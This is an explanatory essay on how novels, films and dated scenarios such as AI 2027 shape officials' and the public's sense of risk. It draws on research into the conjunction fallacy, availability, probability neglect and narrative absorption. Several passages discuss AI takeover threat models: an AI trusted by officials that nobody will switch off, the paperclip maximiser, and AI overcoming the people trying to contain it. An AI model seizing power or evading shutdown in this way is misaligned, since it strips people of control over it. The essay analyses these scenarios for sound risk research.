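Reagan also read Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986), in which the Soviet Union runs short of oil and attacks NATO without using nuclear weapons. According to Montgomery and Nelson, he read it to prepare for his October 1986 summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Other accounts have him recommending it to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, after the summit. Both could be true. If he read it to prepare, he may have been looking for guidance, but he may have recommended it afterwards only because he enjoyed it or found that it confirmed his views.

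Even if Reagan finished the book on the plane to Iceland, it is hard to name a decision that came from it. The two leaders discussed enormous cuts in nuclear weapons but failed to agree, mainly because Reagan would not accept Soviet limits on testing his planned missile defence. He had announced that project in March 1983, more than three years before the novel came out. The plot doesn't clearly support any position at the talks either. A reader could conclude that NATO might survive without nuclear weapons, or that a Soviet Union with fewer missiles to fear would be more likely to invade.

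The retired British general John Hackett was much more direct. In *The Third World War* (1978), which he wrote with several advisers, Soviet forces invade West Germany in August 1985, and NATO holds them off because its members have strengthened their conventional forces just in time. This normative scenario presents rearmament as desirable and is meant to show how narrowly NATO escapes defeat. NATO did spend more on conventional forces in the following years, but its governments had already agreed in 1977 to aim for higher defence spending, so Hackett was arguing for a policy that had official support. He may have contributed by making that policy easier to defend in public, rather than by changing ministers' minds.

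Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997), a novel about an engineered virus released in New York, seems more closely linked to spending. Montgomery and Nelson report that President Clinton increased American investment in biodefence after reading it, even though its premise was biologically implausible. They do not say how much of the increase was due to the novel.

Clinton had other reasons to worry about biological weapons. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas, and investigators found that it had also tried to use germs. Iraq admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons. These events might have led Clinton to raise spending even if he had not read the novel. To separate the novel's effect from theirs, a historian would look for a programme that officials had rejected and Clinton revived after reading it, or a budget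 that rose by more than his advisers had asked for.

The implausible biology matters less if the money went to general preparations. Hospitals that can recognise an unusual disease quickly are useful against many outbreaks, including natural ones. But it matters a great deal if officials buy a defence against the book's particular virus, because they would be spending money on something that can't happen. The doubtful infection rate in Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise, raised the same problem.

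Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994), a bestseller in which an airliner crashes into the US Capitol, came close to describing a real danger but apparently did nothing to improve the official response to it. Seven years later, when American agencies received warnings about aircraft as weapons, they still considered such a plot highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson recount that on the day of the September 11 attacks, Clancy gave an interview as a terrorism expert because of the crash scene in his novel. Lists of influential fiction tend to leave out cases like this, which makes fiction look more powerful than it is.

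### Fiction remembered as experience

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, whom Montgomery and Nelson cite for several of these cases, proposed in 2017 that people can use fiction somewhat as they use real experience. They call the impressions people get from stories "synthetic experiences". An official who has never been aboard a submarine may get a sense from a thriller of how a captain behaves under attack, and may draw on it years later without thinking about where it came from. This can happen even if the official knows the plot was invented, because a reader may doubt the plot and still trust the background details.

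The idea is especially plausible for nuclear war, which no president or general has experienced. Leaders can only imagine the aftermath of an attack through briefings, exercises and stories, and a story is likely to contain more about people than a list of targets does. The idea would also explain why people who write fictional intelligence care so much about realistic technical detail, since their readers are supposed to use what they learn.

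However, leaders may just remember the stories they agree with. Reagan already believed in deterrence and feared nuclear war when he watched *The Day After*, and he wrote down both as his reaction to it. If stories give people synthetic experience, as Daniel and Musgrave argue, they should sometimes teach people something new, as real experience does. When a leader's opinions are the same after a story as before it, we can't tell whether their theory is right or he simply agreed with the story, however strong his emotion.

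Reagan came closer to learning something from *WarGames*, which raised a question that he does not seem to have considered before. But he treated the film as a story rather than as an experience, and asked the military whether its events could happen. Vessey's staff could then compare the plot with what the Pentagon knew about its own computers, and they might have told him that it was nonsense. Officials have no such chance to correct an impression that a leader has absorbed without noticing, and historians will find no record of it in the files.

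## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

Adding an event to a story can never make the story more likely, because every future in which the longer story happens is also one in which the shorter story happens. Suppose that in one story an AI model is stolen from an American company, and a longer version adds that the president orders the military to guard the company's data centres. Some thefts would not lead to such an order, so the longer story is less likely.

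A story can be unlikely even when a reader is right to find each step likely. The probability that all the steps happen is found by multiplying the probability of the first by the probability of each later step, given those before it. If ten steps are each 90 per cent likely on this basis, the probability of the whole story is about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 11 per cent.

Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic. The later steps in a chain may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. If the first three steps are 80 per cent likely and the other seven are 95 per cent likely, the story has a chance of about 36 per cent, not the 11 per cent it would have if all ten were 80 per cent likely. A sceptic can also split one step into five and give each a modest probability, which makes the whole story look very unlikely. However the steps are divided, a story is no more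 likely than the least likely event in it.

### A Soviet invasion of Poland

People often break this rule without noticing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported a test they ran in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent.

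The forecasters thus rated the combination more than three times as likely as one of its parts, which is the conjunction fallacy. They made a similar error on a question about oil, as did 245 Canadian students on a question about a flood. In each case, one group judged the outcome alone and a different group judged it with a cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judges | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
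|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think mentioning the invasion misleads people because they find it more natural to ask whether an invasion would lead to a suspension of relations than to ask how likely both events are. A forecaster might give an invasion a 1 per cent chance, and a suspension a 40 per cent chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is then 0.4 per cent, but the 40 per cent figure is hard to ignore. Readers of a long scenario are in a similar position at every step, because the writer prompts them to ask what would follow from the last event.

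Adding a cause does most to make a story seem likely when the cause is plausible but not obvious. The effect was smaller for oil, perhaps because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil use already has prices in mind. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling by how likely they were. 23 per cent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50 per cent did so when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The man could have had many other motives, so naming one made the finding less likely, but it also gave the students a reason to believe it.

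Whether added events make a scenario seem more likely depends on how they are connected, so Montgomery and Nelson oversimplify when they apply this research to AI and conclude that the more events a scenario contains, the more likely it will seem. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58 per cent chose the pair. Only 29 per cent did when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. Contradictory details can even make a description less believable. Scenario writers choose events that explain one another, because a scenario without causes is of little use to a planner, but these causal links also make a good scenario seem more likely than it is.

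The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but not with his attempt to overturn the original findings. Those findings already include evidence that supports Gigerenzer. When students estimated percentages, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for all men who had had heart attacks. When students instead estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this mistake. The share fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

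People can therefore follow the rule when the question makes it easy to see. The rule is harder to see in a dated scenario, because readers see one sequence of events rather than 100 cases they can count, and they rarely see the bare outcome beside the story for comparison. The forecasters in Istanbul did not see the two together either, so their test is a better guide to how people read scenarios than a test that shows both versions on the same page.

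The forecasters may also have learned something from the question. Someone who had never considered an invasion of Poland would be right to raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after reading about one. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and Western governments had feared a Soviet invasion even before then, so the question probably reminded the forecasters of a danger they already knew about. The possibility that readers learn something matters more for AI scenarios, because few people know all the ways a crisis could start.

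### What comes easily to mind

A story also makes an event easier to imagine, and people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested it on 97 students before the American presidential election of 1976. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Imagining a result seems to have been enough to cause this difference, since asking some students to explain the result as well had no further effect.

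In the second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a successful college football team were more likely to predict that it would earn a place in a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Imagining an outcome may affect a general impression of whether things will go well or badly more than it affects a precise estimate, but one experiment with 93 students isn't enough to establish that.

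Carroll had some students imagine each candidate winning, so the two influences were balanced. Readers of a scenario have no such balance. Someone who spends an hour following OpenBrain through AI 2027 has imagined that future in far more detail than Carroll's students imagined an election. The same reader has probably spent no time imagining a future in which AI improves slowly, companies argue about copyright and no president faces an urgent decision. Such a future would be tedious to read about, but that doesn't affect how likely it is.

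A specific event can be easier to think of than the wider class that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and they produced 6.4 on average. Other students, asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, produced only 2.9, although every word in the first class also belongs to the second. Further groups guessed how many words of each kind they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median guesses were 13.4 and 4.7. Similarly, a reader may find it easier to picture China stealing an American model, followed by a crisis over Taiwan, than to picture "an international crisis involving AI", which covers that case and all the others.

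Memory has the same effect as imagination. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply just after an earthquake, then fall steadily as people forget. The risk may be no higher in the month after the earthquake than in the month before. The Cold War fallacies that Kanwisher listed rest on similar mental shortcuts.

Familiarity with existing AI systems can also make planners overlook dangers. Montgomery and Nelson warn that planners may concentrate on these systems and disregard new uses that would be more disruptive. A vivid scenario can correct this by making unfamiliar dangers come to mind more easily. It is hard to tell when a scenario has overcorrected, because a danger that comes to mind too easily feels no different from one that comes to mind as easily as it should.

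More examples do not necessarily make something seem more common. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall times when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall six rated themselves as more assertive than those who had to recall twelve, apparently because twelve were hard to think of. One AI disaster story that is easy to imagine might therefore persuade a reader more than a dozen that are hard to imagine.

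### Fear and the odds

A frightened reader may react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. This probability neglect differs from the conjunction fallacy because the reader may know that a catastrophe is unlikely but not let this affect what they want done about it.

Sunstein relies especially on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary study that carried some risk of either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

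| Risk | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the probability from 1 to 99 per cent multiplied the amount people would pay to avoid losing money by 18, but raised the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock by less than half. Fear could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of pricing a shock. Anybody can work out that avoiding a 99 per cent chance of losing $20 is worth about $20, but a shock has no known price, so people may have named any moderate sum that seemed reasonable.

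Sunstein's own experiment is a better test of fear, because everyone in it put a price on the same harm. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and he described the cancer to some of them as gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, a risk ten times as large raised the average payment from $71 to $194, or 173 per cent. With the gruesome description, it raised the average from $133 to $241, or 81 per cent. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each of the four groups had only about 20 students.

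The evidence that people handle small probabilities badly is stronger than the evidence that fear is the reason. According to Sunstein, one study found that people would pay about the same to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million, though the researchers made no special effort to frighten them. People also tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe". In another study he cites, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single trip was 1 in 4 million.

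A reader of a doomsday story about AI may therefore move from ignoring the danger to finding it intolerable, without considering anything in between. Such a reader might support the same measures whether the chance of extinction was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. That would be a mistake if the right figure were known. But Sunstein allows that people who can't assign any probability might do well to focus on the worst case, which is close to Clarke's defence of possibilistic thinking. Fear is easier to justify where experts disagree by a factor of a thousand than where the odds are well known, as with car accidents.

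### Absorbed readers

People read stories differently than they read arguments. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) define "transportation" as absorption in a story, which combines attention, mental images and feeling. They propose that an absorbed reader is less able or less willing to argue with the writer's claims.

In three of their four experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more they tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that violence is likely. In the second experiment, 69 students then reread the text and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed readers circled fewer of these.

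This fits the idea that absorption weakens counter-argument, but the effect could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to become absorbed. To find out which came first, Green and Brock had to change how absorbed people were. They told some students to imagine themselves as a character and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The instructions had little effect, and several students said they had tried to look for difficult words but got caught up in the story.

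The fourth experiment used a story about a starving boy and his dog on the ice, which students found less gripping. This time the instructions did reduce absorption, and readers also agreed less with the story. This is better evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, but it does not prove that it does so by making readers argue less against the story. Absorbed readers also feel more for the characters and might adopt a belief out of sympathy.

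It made little difference overall whether Green and Brock presented the murder as a newspaper report or as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the second experiment, 25 of the 69 students could not say correctly afterwards whether the events had happened. Among those who could, the label affected two of the four sets of beliefs measured. If an AI scenario opens with a statement that it is not a prediction, this may therefore help readers who remember the statement, but many will not remember it.

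The notes to AI 2027 might do more, because a reader who checks why OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model has to stop following the plot. The most absorbed readers are probably the least likely to check. It is also unclear how long a story's influence lasts. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research, write that stories change people "at least temporarily". A story about a murder in a shopping mall is very different from one about a race to superintelligence, but other researchers have tested stories about AI directly.

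### Experts and officials

Reading several scenarios instead of one does not necessarily help. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, then give probabilities for outcomes of which only one could happen. These probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to more.

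Suppose an expert reads three scenarios, one in which AI progress stalls, one in which it continues steadily and one in which it accelerates. Each is convincing while the expert is reading it, and the expert gives them probabilities of 40, 50 and 45 per cent. Each estimate looks reasonable alone, but they add up to 135 per cent because the expert found reasons to believe in each future without lowering the probability of the others.

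The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, were more inclined to dismiss a scenario that did not fit it. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but the open-mindedness that normally helped them also led them to believe too many stories. With a set like the British government's five AI scenarios, which come without probabilities, a reader could think each one 40 per cent likely and nobody would notice that the total was 200 per cent.

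Government officials may also be overconfident before they read any story. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials, who were attending courses at four defence colleges, estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time.

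The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. For example, half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. In a scenario, the writer has already imagined much of how the statement might be true.

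Most of the questions concerned present facts, but officials were at least as overconfident on the smaller number about future events. They answered quickly in a survey, and would presumably take more care over a real decision. The 58 per cent figure also depends on how tricky the questions were, though the 110 per cent figure does not, because each statement appeared alongside its opposite. Friedman did not give anyone a scenario to read, so his results describe the kind of person who might read an AI scenario in a defence ministry, but not how the scenario would affect them.

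Officials were also overconfident when they doubted a statement. Statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. That rate does not apply directly to AI scenarios, because a long story about the future is far less likely to be true than a survey statement. But it suggests that an official who dismisses an AI scenario out of hand may be making the same kind of mistake as one who is certain of it. Officials who spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups had an average score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better), but they would have scored better still by answering "50 per cent" throughout.

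### An unlikely story about a likelier danger

Readers are sometimes right to become more worried after reading a detailed AI scenario. Suppose a reader thinks AI could never take power because people would switch it off. In the race ending of AI 2027, officials trust the AI and the president fears that any pause would help China, so nobody who could switch it off wants to. If the reader had not thought of this, they have learned a way that safeguard could fail and may reasonably raise their estimate of the danger.

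Readers should raise their estimate of an outcome's likelihood only as far as the mechanism described in the story is likely to work in reality. OpenBrain's approval rating and its type of defence contract are no reason to raise the estimate, because these details make the story more lifelike but slightly less likely. But readers meet the mechanism and the incidental details in the same paragraph and can't easily tell afterwards which of them was convincing.

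Critics of AI scenarios make a different mistake when they assume that an improbable story means an improbable danger. Suppose a specific story has a 1 per cent chance of happening, but its outcome has a 15 per cent chance because many other stories also lead to it. Proving that the story can't happen lowers the chance of the outcome only to about 14 per cent. Almost any detailed account of the next five years is improbable, including the ones in which everything goes well, so a story's improbability does not refute its warning.

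People who judge a danger by its most convincing story may even underestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a safety system can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 1.5 per cent chance, the chance that it fails somehow is about 14 per cent, but none of the ten failures would make a convincing story. Someone who reads about one of them might give it a 5 per cent chance and dismiss the others, overestimating that failure but underestimating the total risk.

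Montgomery and Nelson discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips fills the world with them and exterminates humanity in a war over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and complain that it draws attention away from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power or harms people. But an AI that wins a war against humanity has done both. By the conjunction rule, the paperclip story must be less likely than the wider danger that includes it, so its implausibility is not evidence that the wider danger is unlikely. Their complaint is fair if people remember the paperclips but forget the point of the example, that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might still try to acquire the resources people depend on.

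A critic can weaken a warning much more by attacking a step that every route needs. Every route to humans losing control of AI requires AI that can overcome the people and machines trying to contain it. If a critic shows that this is half as likely as an author thought, the 15 per cent falls to 7.5. Buterin's objection that defenders will have new technology too is of this kind, because it would apply to many stories besides AI 2027. Disputing the theft of Agent-2's weights would weaken the warning less, since a company could lose control of a model that nobody had stolen.

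If authors answer every objection by saying that the catastrophe could happen some other way, but don't describe the other ways or estimate how likely they are, no criticism can count against their claim. The 15 per cent estimate needs its own evidence, which a more detailed version of the 1 per cent story can't supply. A hundred unlikely routes to the same disaster might add up to 15 per cent or to a tenth of 1 per cent.

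## Do stories about AI change what people fear and support?

Critics of doomsday stories about AI often complain that the stories distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

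The complaint can mean that the public worries less about present harms, or that officials spend less time on them. Researchers have tested the first claim directly, though with headlines instead of stories.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

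The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. The average would rise by about this much if one reader in four raised their rating by a point and the rest didn't change theirs.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would probably look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop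 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely. However, the third experiment did not exactly repeat the second. It had no British participants, and each person answered questions about every harm on the list instead of one of each kind.

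People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes but rated their impact about the same, even though human extinction ought to be far worse than a biased hiring system. They may have used the scale to mark each danger as serious rather than to compare them, so similar scores don't necessarily mean they cared about both equally.

A legislature has limited time. If a committee has 40 hours for AI this year and spends 10 of them on superintelligence, it has 30 left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about biased software as they were before. A research funder with a fixed budget faces the same constraint. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or funders, so their results don't show that either group can take up catastrophic risk without neglecting something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise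 interprets the results as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Anyone who claims that stories about future AI distract officials from present harms has to show what those officials would have done otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of this claim, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. Similarly, a government that holds a summit on superintelligence and does nothing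 about facial recognition might have done nothing about it anyway.

### Emails to legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the nearest thing to a test of legislators' attention, a field experiment from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on further material, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent, a difference too small to show that either worked better.

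These are relative increases. If 10 offices in 100 responded to the control email, 13 or 14 would respond to a story. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may well have been the one who clicked.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples of its stories the growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. The stories were not scenarios about the future. Legislators engaged as much with ethical issues as with economic and geopolitical ones. A story about a present harm can apparently engage them as much as one about a rival power, at least when the two arrive in separate emails. The experiment could not show whether offices that read about one issue spent less time on another.

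### The year on its own

A dated scenario might frighten people more than an undated one because the danger seems close. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 on 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a short text saying that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year this AI would arrive. A control group got no date.

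The earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text, they found more concern about unemployment from technology than in the control group, but the same policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the increase in concern modest.

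When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date less than two years away. That could be right, but it is easy to read too much into this result, because one group can pass the threshold for significance while another just misses it, even if their answers are almost the same.

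The experiment tested a forecast of a few paragraphs, not a story. AI 2027 gives a date and a chain of events meant to explain it, and that explanation may make an early date believable. People may also react differently now that many more have used AI at work. But the result counts against the idea that moving the predicted date of a catastrophe from 2060 to 2030 is enough to make readers demand action.

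### Writing yourself into the future

Stories can also make a danger feel closer by showing what it would do to the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write such stories. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening in which some event disrupts their life, and suggests words as they continue. The stories in these experiments were about risks other than AI.

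The first experiment had 1,007 participants. Some spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Others read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new therapy. The rest used the same writing system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its readers got a scenario from a NATO workshop about how such an attack would affect everyday life.

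Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the issue felt to people's own lives, and how much they supported spending on it and similar policies. They give the results in standard deviations. A gain of half a standard deviation would take someone from the middle of a group to a place above about 69 per cent of it. The table shows how much higher people scored after writing their own story:

| Issue and measure | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
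|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made science funding and satellite security feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly increased support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellites are less polarising than science funding. However, they also changed the questions between experiments, which may explain some of the difference. The first experiment, on science funding, measured support with two items whose scores barely changed, while the second used seven sliders chosen to leave people more room to increase their support.

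Subtracting the columns roughly shows the effect of just reading a story, compared with unrelated writing. The cancer story and the satellite scenario made their issues feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations. Support fell by 0.06 after the cancer story and rose by 0.13 after the satellite scenario, but both changes could be due to chance. This comparison is more relevant to published scenarios, because their readers don't add their own job or commute to the story. The NATO text is also close to the "useful fiction" that armed forces commission, and its readers seem to have felt the danger without wanting much more done about it.

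The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the issue. In the science-funding experiment, personal stories raised support among the less familiar half by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading a story, but barely raised it among the rest. A scenario about AI might similarly influence a minister who is new to the subject more than the officials who brief them.

Feeling that an issue was close to home also seemed to matter more than being absorbed in the story, which is in some tension with Green and Brock's emphasis on absorption. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not randomly assign people to feel close or absorbed, so their analysis can't establish which of the two changed anybody's mind. If closeness matters more, AI 2027 is at a disadvantage, because most of it takes place in an AI company and the White House.

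### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that people got from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, in research published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority. They varied whether a question used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked people which science fiction films and series they had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half.

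Neither the phrase nor the reminder about films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. The link with viewing habits alone is weak evidence that films change opinions, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The effect of question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but the effect appeared only among the keenest fans.

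The researchers concluded that most people oppose these weapons for their own reasons. The experiment only partly supports this, because it tested a phrase and a reminder, and no participants watched a film as part of it. If decades of films had already made almost everyone slightly more wary of armed robots, a reminder during the experiment might have had no further effect.

Arguments that a weapon is necessary may have more effect. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. A dominance story about a rival building the technology first makes much the same case for necessity.

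Results for the whole public can also hide groups that react in opposite ways. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes research finding that beliefs about the end of the world go along with different responses to dangers such as AI, with some believers wanting to prevent them and others to ignore them. A doomsday story that made the first group more active and the second more fatalistic could affect many people without changing the average.

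### Arguments and slogans

Advocates who warn about AI have tested their own messages, usually with weaker methods. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

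People twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50 per cent to about 70, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next.

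The study has no comparison group, because everyone who filled in the survey attended the event. The audience had chosen to hear a talk on this subject, and its median answer before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may also have felt they should give a higher number after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, is one of the study's two authors.

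Among the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points, and they also became more confident in their answers. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern matches the As-If Machine results. The newcomers' extra confidence is a little worrying, since they had spent only an hour on a question that divides specialists.

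The event tested an argument rather than a story. So did an older experiment in which readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's previous blog, read essays about the danger of AI. Their concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, according to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

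This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them would change a person's mind or that the extinction messages had no effect. The rankings also depend heavily on wording. One mental health message, written as a very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Each theme had only three messages, so extinction might have ranked higher with better-written ones.

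Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that AI 2027 works less well on the public because people underestimate exponential growth, which makes the story feel unrealistic. This is plausible, but they did not test it or show anyone the scenario.

### What nobody has tested

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published randomised test of AI 2027 or of the videos based on it, which is surprising given the size of the audience. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, made a documentary that follows the plot from the first AI agents to the choice between racing and slowing down. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (80,000 Hours, 2025) introduced the documentary in July 2025. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that by late December it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing, which works out to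 about nine and a half minutes per view. Like the audience figures for *The Day After*, these don't show whether the film changed anyone's opinion.

The closest substitute is a pilot with 42 members of an online discussion group, most of whom probably already knew a good deal about AI. About half first imagined being the American president in a scenario where a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to give it control of its military, and every adviser recommends an immediate strike. They had to say whether they would order the strike. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years.

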